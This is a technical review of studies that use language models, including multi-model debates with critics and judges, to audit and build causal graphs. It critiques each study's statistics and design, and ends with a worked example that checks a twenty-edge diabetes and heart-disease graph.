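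Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2024) give an example in *CausalChat* using data on 398 cars, where the algorithm left four links undirected, including the one between an engine's number of cylinders and its displacement (the volume of those cylinders). Anyone who knows engines can tell which way that link should point, but in many fields experts are hard to find. Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* that one reversed arrow may also create a loop, and the algorithm may then reverse a correct arrow to remove it.

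### The causal debate chart

The 2023 paper proposed GPT-4 as a substitute for the missing expert. For each pair of variables, GPT-4 answered ten questions with a rating from 1 (weak) to 4 (strong). Two questions were general: does changing A change B, and does changing B change A? The other eight covered every combination of higher and lower in both directions. These ratings for one edge are made up:

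| Question | Graduation rate as cause | Life expectancy as cause |
|---|---|---|
| A change causes a change | 4 | 2 |
| Higher causes higher | 3 | 3 |
| Higher causes lower | 1 | 1 |
| Lower causes higher | 1 | 1 |
| Lower causes lower | 3 | 3 |

The causal debate chart shows the two columns as back-to-back bars to make clear which variable "wins". One model gives all ten ratings, and no models argue with each other, despite the chart's name. Here, the general ratings favour graduation as the cause, while the specific ratings are tied. If the two 3s in the last column were 1s, both sets of ratings would favour graduation.

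GPT-4 got the direction right in 103 of 110 answers in the 2023 tests, but with ten questions per pair, those answers cover only 11 pairs. *CausalChat* later tested the chart on six students with no training in epidemiology. They resolved 18 links at each of three stages, and got 5 wrong with only a statistical measure of fit, 7 wrong with GPT-4's written answers, and 1 wrong with the chart. The students always used the chart last, when they had the most practice, so it is unclear how much the chart itself helped.

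### The 2024 debate experiment

*A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery* (Sng, Zhang and Mueller, 2024) used the same ten questions to test a judged debate. It is an early study, and newer models have since replaced all six it tested.

1. They ran a standard algorithm called PC on data about life expectancy. The resulting graph had nine variables, including violent crime and the supply of primary care physicians, and 18 edges, one of them undirected.
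2. Six models each answered the ten questions about every edge, which made 108 audits.
3. Each audit ended in one of three verdicts: causality, no causality, or "hallucination". The last meant that the general and specific ratings contradicted each other, as in the table above.
4. The six models repeated the audits with a reference text that described the edges.
5. Finally, two models debated each edge before a third, which Sng and colleagues call the arbiter.

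To make sure the debaters disagreed, the experimenters gave each its own text. One text stated that A strongly affects B but B does not affect A, and the other stated the reverse. The judge, which had no text, gave a final rating for a question based on both debaters' responses and its own knowledge. There was only one round. The experimenters checked the judge's ten ratings for contradictions.

| Who gave the ratings | Edges with a contradiction |
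|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 5 of 18 (27.8%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 5 (27.8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 9 (50.0%) |
| Llama 3 8B alone | 10 (55.6%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B alone | 12 (66.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 13 (72.2%) |
| Gemini, after Claude argued for A and GPT-4 for B | 2 (11.1%) |
| Gemini, with those sides swapped | 1 (5.6%) |
| GPT-4, after Gemini argued for A and Claude for B | 3 (16.7%) |
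| GPT-4, with those sides swapped | 3 (16.7%) |

The debates averaged 12.5%, and Sng and colleagues give an average of 13.9% for the models with the reference text. They conclude that debate works about as well as a reference text and did slightly better here.

### What the contradiction rates can support

The 13.9% appears to be an arithmetic error. The published rates with the reference text are 5.6% for four of the six models, 16.7% for Mixtral and 27.8% for Llama. These average 11.1%, or 12 contradictions in 108 audits, which would put debate slightly behind.

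Sng and colleagues state that the reference text was also a mock. It restated each edge of the algorithm's own graph as a sentence, for example that the rate of primary care physicians "strongly affects" life expectancy. A model that only repeats such a text will be consistent and will approve every arrow under audit, including the wrong ones.

The judges' own contradiction rate of 27.8% is a fairer baseline for debate than the six models' average of 50%, because the judges were the two models that had contradicted themselves least on these edges. On average, debate removed about three of the judge's five contradictions. The best and worst line-ups differ by only two edges, which is too few to say which models make the best debaters or judges.

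Even a drop of three edges could be partly chance, because a model may give a different verdict when it answers the same questions again. The published results list the arrow from variable 6 to variable 1 twice, and four of the six models have different verdicts in the two entries. The results also list variables 1 and 7 once in each direction. The ten questions are the same for both directions, but two models' verdicts differ. If these are real repeats and not misprints, 6 of 12 verdicts changed on repetition. Gemini's verdicts did not change.

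The experiment didn't include a second reading by the judge alone, which would have measured this variation directly. It also didn't test taking the median of three ratings from the judge alone, which would use as many answers as a debate and could remove many chance contradictions without any argument.

The debate may also have made the ratings consistent in an unhelpful way. On the general questions, one debater had reason to answer 4 and the other 1. A judge who always chose a rating midway between the two would rate both directions the same, which counts as "no causality" under the rules. The judge would then never contradict itself, even though it had learned nothing about the edge. Sng and colleagues report only the contradiction rates for the debates, so we can't tell how often this happened.

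They acknowledge that the results do not show whether the debates reached the right verdicts, and suggest a test on a graph whose true edges are known. They also recommend leaving out the opposing texts in practice, although they tested the method with those texts included.

### Consistent and wrong

In the made-up example, swapping the two columns after changing the 3s to 1s would give ratings that were just as consistent but pointed the other way. Real models make this kind of stable mistake. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about 40 policies whose effects researchers had measured. One question was about fining parents who collect their children late from daycare, which made lateness more common. Asking every question ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept repeating the same wrong answers.

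Agreement between models has the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025), one model proposed arrows and a second checked them. Both accepted an arrow from physical activity to sleep quality that was not statistically significant in the data. The arrow may still be correct, but the models' agreement did not reveal this lack of statistical support.

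An auditor can also check whether all the claims about a set of variables are compatible. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, tested models' lists of causal claims about seven variables, including life expectancy. A list could not contain loops, and if it included effects of A on B and of B on C, it also had to include an effect of A on C. Only one list satisfied every rule, and it linked every pair of variables, so it ruled out almost nothing. In a separate test of claimed effect sizes, random numbers passed on average while several models' claims failed. Jahn and Janzing therefore treat a failure as evidence against a set of claims, but a pass as inconclusive.

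The largest direct test of accuracy comes from Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They asked 12 open models about every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, about 2.5 million questions in all. The models had to say whether A directly causes B. The table shows how often they wrongly said yes:

| True relation in the published graph | Wrongly accepted as a direct arrow |
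|---|---|
| B directly causes A | 36.0% |
| A affects B only through other variables | 40.0% |
| Neither of these | 28.2% |

The model stated a confidence of at least 80% in more than 80% of the mistakes in the first two rows. Some of these mistakes may be defensible, since each published graph reflects its makers' choices about how much detail to include.

Agreement across different wordings of a question was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, but still a weak one. Kumar and colleagues worded each question five ways. When they kept only the arrows that a larger model accepted in at least four of the five, the share of accepted arrows that were correct rose from 25% to 33%.

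These errors also show a gap in the 2024 debates. The two debaters argued for direct effects in opposite directions, and neither had to argue that the effect was indirect or absent. Yet direction may be the easier question. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a model was right 93.3% of the time about which way an arrow points and 66.4% of the time about whether there should be an arrow.

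Contradictory ratings can still help an auditor decide which arrows to check more closely, but consistent ratings are not enough to approve an arrow. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) found that models were fairly consistent when the experimenters reworded a causal question, but much less consistent when the question reversed the true relation.

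### What a sound repeat would need

- **Known answers.** The graph should contain planted errors, including reversed arrows, direct arrows that should be indirect, and missing arrows. The tester then counts false acceptances and false rejections.
- **Unfamiliar graphs.** A model may have seen a published graph in training. Kumar and colleagues asked models to reproduce each graph from its name and a short description, and one model came within a single edit of a seven-variable medical graph. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how easily a model could recognise each graph from the prompt, and how much of its structure the prompt gave away.
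- **Free debaters.** They should be able to argue for no direct arrow, and should not receive texts that tell them what to believe.
- **Fair comparisons.** The same judge should audit every edge alone, and again in a vote of equal cost. The tester should choose the judge on different edges from those in the final test.

The closest later audit is *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Three algorithms first draw the graph separately. If all three give the same answer for a pair of variables, the system accepts it, and it consults a language model only on the remaining pairs. To guard against bias toward whichever variable comes first, it asks about direction twice, swapping the order the second time, and discards the result if the answers differ.

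Peng and colleagues then estimate how often the consistent answers are right. They test the model on 30 pairs that the algorithms agree about, treating the agreed answer as correct. If the model's accuracy is a and the algorithms' estimated accuracy is b, both above 0.5, the model's share of the final vote is

(a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³]

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the model gets 89% of the vote. The system estimates separately whether an arrow exists and which way it points.

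On a graph of 76 variables, the result had 28 missing, extra or reversed arrows, compared with 40 for the best single algorithm and 69 for the best rival method that used a language model. When Peng and colleagues let the model decide every disputed pair by itself, it did worse than a majority vote among the algorithms on two of the six published graphs. They infer that the model is less reliable on disputed pairs than its results on the 30 test pairs suggest, which makes sense if the algorithms mostly agree about easy pairs. The full method also did at least as well as its rivals on a newly built graph of 15 variables, which the model could not have memorised.

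This study supplies the known answers, a new graph, and comparisons with a vote and with a model working alone, but it doesn't include a debate. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (2026) also reconsiders arrows missing from the graph. Other researchers have used debate to build graphs from scratch, as in *Multi-Agent Causal Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024). None of these studies shows whether debate makes auditing an existing arrow more accurate.

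A test could be fairly small. If a judge alone were right about 70% of edges and a debate raised that to 80%, roughly 300 edges per method would usually be enough to detect the difference. The six published graphs that Peng and colleagues used contain 364 edges in total.

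## Building and repairing a causal graph by debate

The 2024 audit by Sng and colleagues started from a finished graph. Other systems use a proposer, a critic and a judge to draw the graph, or to repair one that an algorithm has drawn. Researchers have tested these systems against published graphs, so the scores measure how many arrows are right, which contradiction rates cannot.

### Scoring a graph

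Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, use a graph of four variables as an example. Education and race both affect occupation, and occupation and education both affect income. Suppose a system leaves out the arrow from education to income and proposes these four:

| Proposed arrow | Compared with the true graph |
|---|---|
| Education → occupation | Correct |
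| Occupation → income | Correct |
| Occupation → race | Reversed |
| Race → income | Invented |

Edge F1 applies the earlier F1 formula to arrows:

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (proposed arrows + true arrows) = 4/8 = 0.5

Structural Hamming distance is the number of changes needed to reach the true graph, so lower is better. Here the distance is 3, because one arrow has to be reversed, one deleted and one added. Some researchers count a reversal as two changes, which makes the distance 4.

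An empty graph has an F1 of 0 and a distance equal to the number of true arrows, again 4 in this example. By the stricter count, a graph with half its arrows right is no closer to the truth than an empty one. In large graphs most pairs of variables have no arrow, so a system can keep its distance low by proposing few arrows. If a graph's distance exceeds the number of true arrows, correcting it takes more changes than drawing the true graph from scratch.

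### MAC: one debate to choose an algorithm, another to revise its graph

Le, Xia and colleagues first posted *Multi-Agent Causal Discovery Using Large Language Models* in 2024 and have since revised it. Their system, MAC, works in four steps:

1. Two debaters read descriptions of the variables and a few rows of data, and argue about which statistical algorithm to use. For 20 temperature variables, one might propose GES, which searches for the graph that best balances fit against complexity. The other might prefer FCI, which allows for unmeasured common causes. A judge decides.
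2. Another agent writes the code and runs the chosen algorithm on all the data.
3. The system turns the resulting graph into text, such as "Hot → Sales", because language models handle text better than a grid of zeros and ones.
4. One debater proposes a graph based on this text and the descriptions, a second proposes a different graph, and a judge chooses between them.

In the last step, the judge compares the two graphs and, for each difference, gives a point to the graph that fits the descriptions better. The graph with more points wins, and the second debater's graph wins ties. The judge has to choose a whole graph, so if one wins by six points to four, the final result includes its versions of the four features on which the other graph was better. The second debater also has instructions to make its graph as different as possible from the first, even if the first is correct.

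Le and colleagues tested MAC with Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Four of the five datasets came from published networks: Cancer and Earthquake (5 variables and 4 arrows each), Survey (6 and 6), and Child (20 and 25), which concerns heart disease in newborns. The fifth, Auto, has five measurements for each of 392 cars. The comparison covered five statistical algorithms and four methods that use a language model. They scored the results on each dataset by edge F1, the distance, and a normalised version of the distance.

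With Gemini, MAC came first on 10 of the 15 scores, including five ties. It tied with Exact Search, a purely statistical algorithm, on Earthquake, where both reconstructed the graph perfectly, and with ReAct, a way of prompting a single model, on two of the Cancer scores. GES, another statistical algorithm, had the lowest distance on Auto (3.0, compared with 4.3 for MAC) and Cancer (1.3, compared with 2.0), and LiNGAM, also statistical, had the lowest on Survey (2.7, compared with 4.0). On Child, MAC's distance was 24.3 with Gemini, barely better than the 25 of an empty graph, but 15.7 with DeepSeek-R1.

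The published scores also make it possible to separate the parts of the system. The table gives edge F1, averaged over the three language models where one took part:

| Dataset | Algorithm chosen by debate | Best of the five algorithms | One prompt | Second debate alone | Full MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Auto | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Earthquake | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
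| Cancer | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Survey | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The algorithms chosen in the first debate averaged 0.20, worse than the 0.31 that a random choice among the five would have averaged. The comparison is not exact, because the debaters' list may not have included all five.

It is harder to tell how much the second debate helped. Without the algorithm's graph, the debate averaged 0.63, only slightly better than the 0.59 for a single prompt. Le and colleagues also tested a version that kept the algorithm's graph but removed the second debater and the judge. This single-agent version cost about half as much as full MAC and averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72 for full MAC. On Survey with GPT-4o, the debate raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.79. But the single agent did worse than a plain prompt with no data. Perhaps the poor starting graph caused errors that the debate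 corrected, or perhaps the single-agent version was a weak comparison. A vote among several answers, at the same cost as full MAC, would have been a fairer comparison.

Extra rounds of debate did not help. When Le and colleagues tried one to five rounds, scores mostly settled after the first and got worse on the Survey and Auto datasets. MAC used 16 to 25 times as many tokens as the simpler prompting methods, and up to half of those tokens went to writing and debugging code.

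The results may also come from fewer runs than the ten the paper reports. Ten whole-number distances cannot average 24.33, and the published averages and spreads for MAC are consistent with three runs.

### Decider, Critic and Arbiter

The system in Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models*, uses no data. It takes the variables three at a time. A Decider proposes the arrows among them, a Critic checks the proposal and may argue against it, and an Arbiter settles any disagreement. Confidence in an arrow depends on how often it appears across the sets of three. The model then removes arrows that an indirect path already explains, and a program removes the least supported arrow from each remaining loop.

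Cai and colleagues report the highest F1 of any method they compared on all three networks they present. The true numbers of arrows, from bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, put the distances in perspective:

| | Cancer | Alarm | Hailfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 5 | 37 | 56 |
| Distance of an empty graph (true arrows) | 4 | 46 | 66 |
| Distance, one prompt | 2.6 | 133.2 | 103.2 |
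| Distance, three agents | 0 | 92.8 | 245.2 |
| F1, one prompt | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| F1, three agents | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The three agents reconstructed the tiny Cancer network perfectly. Their Alarm graph was about twice as far from the true graph as a graph with no edges would be, and their Hailfinder graph was almost four times as far.

Cai and colleagues consider the single prompt's lower distance on Hailfinder misleading because the prompt left about 22 of the 56 variables without any arrows. That is a fault, but connecting every variable helps only if the arrows are right. If a reversal counts as two changes, the agents' scores imply that they proposed about 220 arrows on Hailfinder, of which about 20 were correct, and about 78 on Alarm, of which about 15 were correct.

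Indirect effects are a likely cause of the extra arrows. Each pair of Hailfinder variables belongs to 54 sets of three. If A affects B only through C, the effect can look direct in the 53 sets that don't include C. The later step was supposed to remove these redundant arrows, but evidently left many in place.

Cai and colleagues do not report how well the Decider does alone, so we don't know how much the Critic and Arbiter contribute. A stronger model may matter more than the extra roles. In Peng and colleagues' tests of CauTion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew the Alarm graph without data or debate and reached an F1 of 0.49 and a distance of 44, which is only slightly better than the distance for an empty graph. With 5,000 rows of data, GES reached a distance of 8 without any language model.

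### Tree-Query: testing an answer by arguing against it

Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, use opposing arguments to measure confidence. Their system, Tree-Query, breaks the question about each pair of variables into four:

1. Is there a backdoor path, meaning a connection through a common cause?
2. Are the two variables independent?
3. Does an unmeasured common cause affect both?
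4. Which variable causes the other?

The system asks the last three questions twice, once with any backdoor path blocked and once assuming there is none. Each time, a panel of "experts" votes. The experts are the same model with different instructions, such as to think about interventions or statistical independence.

Three personas, called Contrarian, Deceiver and Hater, then argue for the opposite answer. The panel answers again after hearing each one. Its confidence is

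c = (2p − 1) × (1 − average of |pⱼ − p| / p)

where p is the share of the original answers that agreed with the majority, and pⱼ is the share that support the same answer after persona j has argued against it. Suppose 9 of 10 answers are originally yes, and 9, 6 and 3 are yes after the three attacks. The first factor is 0.8. The relative changes are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, with an average of 1/3, so the confidence is 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53.

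The formula lowers the confidence after any change in the answers, including a move towards agreement. If 8 of 10 answers are originally yes and all 10 are yes after every attack, the confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.45. A more basic problem is that the formula measures resistance to argument, which doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. A model that always repeats the same mistake gets a confidence of 1, while an agreeable model's confidence can fall even when its original answer was correct.

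Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with the effect of diet on weight. Given only these two variables, the system concluded with a confidence of 0.98 that diet affects weight, but it also gave a confidence of 0.67 that the two share an unmeasured common cause. Adding exercise as a variable lowered the second figure to 0.24, and adding basal metabolic rate as well lowered it to 0.03. The system had no measurements of anyone's diet or weight, so these changes reflect only how the model's answers shifted when it was given more variable names.

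On published graphs, again without data, Tree-Query reduced the distance from 52–62 to 31–41 with four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters). The baseline used a single prompt for each pair, while Tree-Query asks seven questions and puts each to a panel several times. A plain vote using the same amount of compute might produce part of the gain. Ding and colleagues also do not compare their confidence score with the original share p, which is available before any persona responds.

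A large enough panel is provably almost certain to find the right relation if its members make independent errors and are each right more than half the time. If each member errs 30% of the time and the decision takes four stages, the paper's bound requires 55 members per question for 95% reliability. Copies of one model with different instructions will share many errors, so enlarging the panel may improve reliability much less than the theorem predicts. None of the system's four possible conclusions (independent, linked by a hidden common cause, or an arrow in either direction) describes an effect that runs only through another variable.

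### Consulting a model only on disputed links

Tree-Query questions a model about every pair of variables. CauTion, Peng and colleagues' system from the previous section, asks about a pair only when three statistical algorithms disagree on it and the model's answer could change the weighted vote. If the resulting graph contains a loop, the model can reverse or delete an arrow in the loop, provided the algorithms left that arrow uncertain. If the loop remains, a program deletes the arrows with the weakest support.

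On the network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on about 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs, which left about 97 in dispute. The agreed answers were 99.6% accurate, but about 96% of all pairs have no arrow, so answering "no arrow" every time would already be about 96% accurate. The algorithms were wrong together on about 11 of the agreed pairs. The final graph had 28 errors, so more than a third of them probably came from pairs the model was never asked about.

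Limiting the model's role protects the graph from a weak model. One rival method gives a model the correlations between all the variables and asks it for the whole graph. On Alarm, that method's distance ranged from 13 with the best of six models to 562 with Llama 3.1 8B. CauTion's results varied little between models. Its distance on Alarm was 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 8 for GES alone.

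In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model acts more like a judge. Six statistical algorithms each analyse many random samples of the data, and an algorithm's score for a link is the share of samples in which it finds that link. The system averages the six scores. If the average is close to the threshold for acceptance, GPT-5.5 reads descriptions of the variables, a summary of the data, and each algorithm's assumptions and position on the link. It then gives each algorithm a weight from 0 to 10.

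For example, suppose three algorithms support a link with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The average is exactly 0.5. If the model gives them weights of 8, 2 and 2, the new score is

(8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.70

and the system accepts the link. The new score always lies between the lowest and highest original scores, so the model cannot add a link that every algorithm rejects. It chooses a direction itself only as a last resort, when the algorithms leave a link undirected.

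Li, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score. The system averaged 0.81 over eight datasets, compared with 0.71 when all the algorithms had equal weights and 0.70 when GPT-5.5 drew the whole graph itself. GPT-5.5 was therefore more useful for deciding which algorithm to trust than for drawing the graph itself.

Neither CauTion nor the Causal Ensemble Agent has models argue with each other. A debate could replace the single consultation without adding much computation, since only about 100 of the 2,850 pairs on CauTion's largest network were in dispute, but neither study tested this.

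### Debating questions about a known graph

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) uses debate after the causal graph is settled. In one example, talent and effort both affect admission to an elite university but do not affect each other. Among admitted students, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66, because a less talented student had to work harder to get in. Two models debated whether talent affects effort among these students. DeepSeek-R1 first said yes, citing the correlation. Qwen3 replied that the correlation came from selecting only admitted students, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to no.

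In this method, two models discuss each question without a judge. One answers and the other looks for faults. If they disagree, they exchange up to two more replies, and the last answer is final. The test set, CLadder, has 10,112 questions about known causal graphs. Debate raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. The gains were larger on counterfactual questions, such as whether a student who drank coffee would have scored lower without it. On these, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 67.9% to 80.0% and Qwen3 from 71.5% to 80.4%.

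Debate has an advantage on such questions because the graph and the rules of causal inference determine the answer, so a critic can point to a definite mistake. There may be no such rule for deciding whether an arrow belongs in the graph. CRAwDAD's results are therefore weak evidence that debate can build a graph. They do suggest that debate could help someone interpret a finished graph, although a program can calculate the answer if the question is already in formal notation.

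### Are the models reciting textbook graphs?

Some CLadder questions use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that a model cannot rely on facts from its training data. Tests of graph building usually lack this protection, so a debate between two models that had both memorised a published graph would look like successful reasoning.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* reports that when GPT-5-nano was asked for the arrows of Asia, a textbook network about lung disease, it listed them almost perfectly and omitted only one variable. For the Alarm network, it returned an empty list, even when the prompt told it to do its best. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the whole Asia graph, it drew the graph perfectly, which they took as a sign of possible memorisation.

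*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar reconstruction tests on widely used graphs and concludes that models have probably memorised several of them. Exact recall of a graph is much stronger evidence of memorisation than its presence in the training data, which does not prove memorisation because the model's size and how often the graph appears also matter.

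The results from the debate systems fit this explanation but do not prove it. Cai and colleagues' three agents were perfect on Cancer and poor on Alarm and Hailfinder, but Cancer is also a far easier graph. Le and colleagues acknowledge that memory may account for part of MAC's performance.

Restricting a model to weighting algorithms, as the Causal Ensemble Agent does, reduces the risk but does not remove it. The model is still given the variables' names and each algorithm's position, so it could favour whichever algorithm agrees with a graph it remembers. When Li, Wang and colleagues withheld the names, descriptions and other background, the average score fell to 0.69, slightly below equal weighting. The model's contribution therefore depended on that background, but the test does not show whether the model used general knowledge or its memory of the graph.

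A better reply is to test on unfamiliar graphs, as Peng and colleagues did with their newly built network. Li and Russo assembled random graphs from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims, and their method remained competitive with the alternatives. A model cannot reproduce the whole of such a graph from its training data. That data may still cover each link separately, but this is the kind of knowledge a user wants the model to contribute.

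*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (November 2026) presents the newest of these systems and includes a test of whether the model had already seen the datasets. The test gives the model each dataset's name and the title of its paper, and asks for the number and names of the variables. Results for Sachs, a well-known cell-signalling dataset, are reported separately because the model may have seen it. The study acknowledges that a model could fail to recall the variables and still have learned some of the causal relations.

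### Should a model supply arrows at all?

New graphs would not answer the objection in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) that nobody can tell afterwards what an arrow is based on. It might reflect the data, a common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism. A model can also change a graph in less obvious ways, such as by dropping a variable, forbidding an arrow because of something in the literature, or choosing an arrow's direction to make the graph easier to read.

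Zheng and colleagues therefore want models to help people inspect data, compare algorithms, question assumptions and understand the results. They would not let models supply arrows, directions, prior probabilities or constraints unless a person explicitly adopts a suggestion as an assumption. Their platform, causal-learn+, records the model's suggestions separately from the user's choices and the algorithm's output. They would reconsider if someone trained models that could produce causal conclusions with formal guarantees.

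Li and Russo propose a compromise in which the model suggests directions that can be rejected based on the data. They ask a model five times which arrows the graph should contain or exclude, and keep only the answers it gives every time. They use a suggested arrow only if a statistical algorithm has already found a link between the two variables. A logic program then looks for a graph consistent with the suggestions and the statistical tests. If there is none, it drops the least credible statements until one exists.

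The graph of education, race, occupation and income shows how this method handles conflicting evidence. Of 23 statistical tests on simulated data, one correctly found education and race independent, and another wrongly found them independent among people with the same occupation. Education and race both affect occupation, so they should be correlated among people with the same occupation, just as talent and effort are among admitted students. A standard algorithm accepted both results and left part of the graph undirected. The two results could not both fit with the other tests, so the logic program dropped the wrong one and recovered the true graph. A user can see which statements the program accepted or rejected, which addresses much of the concern about where an arrow came from.

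The other systems in this section would mostly fail the standard set by Zheng and colleagues. Tree-Query comes closest to accepting it, since it presents its results as hypotheses to combine with data. The Causal Ensemble Agent lets a model influence which links stay in the graph, even though Kun Zhang co-wrote both that paper and the one by Zheng and colleagues.

MAC's first debate is closer to the role Zheng and colleagues recommend, because the debaters argue about whether an algorithm's assumptions suit the data. A person could read both arguments and choose the algorithm. But that debate also produced MAC's worst results. Zheng and colleagues support their own proposal with a case study of personality questionnaires, not a comparison of outcomes. They call for benchmarks that measure whether a model's advice improves the choice of method and reduces overinterpretation of the graph.

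## A worked example: checking a twenty-edge causal graph

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much type 2 diabetes raises the risk of heart disease. The analyst has to decide which other variables to adjust for, or hold equal, when comparing people with and without diabetes. A model proposes a causal graph with ten health variables and twenty arrows. The medical evidence below comes from published sources, but the proposal, the answer key and every acceptance rate are invented.

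| Cause | Proposed direct effects |
|---|---|
| Age | Blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease |
| Smoking | HDL cholesterol, heart disease |
| Exercise | Body weight, HDL cholesterol, kidney disease (wrong) |
| Body weight | Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, diabetes, heart disease (wrong) |
| Blood pressure | Kidney disease, heart disease |
| LDL cholesterol | Heart disease, diabetes (wrong) |
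| HDL cholesterol | Heart disease (wrong) |
| Diabetes | Heart disease |
| Kidney disease | Body weight (wrong) |

According to the answer key, 15 arrows are right and 5 are wrong. The key also contains three arrows that the model did not propose: from smoking to diabetes, from diabetes to kidney disease, and from exercise to blood pressure.

The graph links 20 of its 45 pairs of variables, or 44%. That share is typical of causal graphs in published health research. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) examined 144 of these graphs and found a median of 46%.

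### The program checks

A program confirms that every arrow joins two listed variables and that no pair appears twice. It can also enforce rules about direction. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* uses a model to write such rules for each dataset, for example that demographic variables may affect clinical measurements but not the reverse. No arrow here points to age, so the graph passes.

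The program then finds a loop in which body weight affects blood pressure, blood pressure affects kidney disease, and kidney disease affects body weight. Each arrow is plausible. NIDDK's *high blood pressure*, a page from the US institute for kidney disease, explains that high blood pressure damages the kidneys' blood vessels and that damaged kidneys may fail to remove extra fluid. Retained fluid adds weight.

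Feedback like this takes time, as *Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* points out, so an analyst can resolve it by stating when each variable was measured. If the study recorded weight at age 50, blood pressure at 55 and kidney disease at 60, the arrow from kidney disease back to weight is impossible. An analyst who needs to represent the feedback can add weight at 65 as an eleventh variable. *Causal Diagrams* recommends a separate variable for each point in time.

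The program could have deleted the arrow itself if it had those dates. The list in this example has no dates, so the program flags the three arrows and the judge considers all 20.

### One disputed edge

The proposer claims that HDL cholesterol, often called "good cholesterol", directly affects heart disease. It cites observational research, summarised in *CANHEART*, in which each additional standard deviation of HDL cholesterol was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62, 95% interval 0.58 to 0.66).

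The critic objects that smoking affects both HDL cholesterol and heart disease, so the two would be correlated even without the arrow. It cites genetic studies, which are less prone to this problem because they compare people who inherited different HDL levels. According to *CANHEART*, a genetic score for higher HDL gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26). The same method did find an effect for LDL cholesterol, with an odds ratio of 2.13. The critic also cites *HDL and cardiovascular disease* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which reports that drugs that substantially raised HDL cholesterol failed to reduce cardiovascular disease.

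The judge rejects the arrow in both reading orders, with a confidence of 75. The genetic interval excludes the observational estimate of 0.62 but still allows a reduction of up to 32%, so the rejection depends heavily on the drug trials. Wang and Zhang note, however, that laboratory studies consistently find that HDL protects blood vessels, and the genetic study *Elucidating the causal role of age of menarche, adiposity, lipid fractions* still describes HDL as protective against heart disease. Part of the conflict may come from how the variable is defined, since the amount of cholesterol that HDL carries may matter less than what HDL does. The judge records the contrary evidence and marks the edge for an expert.

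### Three judges

Suppose the same judge works under three conditions. Alone, it accepts 90% of right edges and 40% of wrong ones. With a useful critic, it still accepts 90% of right edges but only 30% of wrong ones. With a critic that is too persuasive, it also accepts 30% of wrong edges, but its acceptance of right edges falls to 80%. The edge counts below are averages over many such graphs, so some include halves. Precision is the share of accepted edges that are right. The last column adds up the wrong edges accepted, the right edges rejected and the three edges nobody proposed.

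| Condition | Right edges kept | Wrong edges kept | Precision | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15 | 5 | 75% | 8 |
| Judge alone | 13.5 | 2 | 87% | 6.5 |
| Useful critic | 13.5 | 1.5 | 90% | 6 |
| Overly persuasive critic | 12 | 1.5 | 89% | 7.5 |

Adding the overly persuasive critic gives the graph higher precision than using the judge alone, but the graph loses three correct edges instead of 1.5, and total errors rise from 6.5 to 7.5. Its edge F1 is about 0.76, lower than the unchecked proposal's 0.79.

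The useful critic removes half a wrong edge per graph on average, an effect too small to notice in a single graph. Reliably detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take roughly 350 wrong edges per condition, or fewer if the same edges are judged under both conditions.

Precision also depends on how good the proposal was. If a share q of the proposed edges is right, and the judge accepts a share a of right edges and b of wrong ones, then

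precision = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

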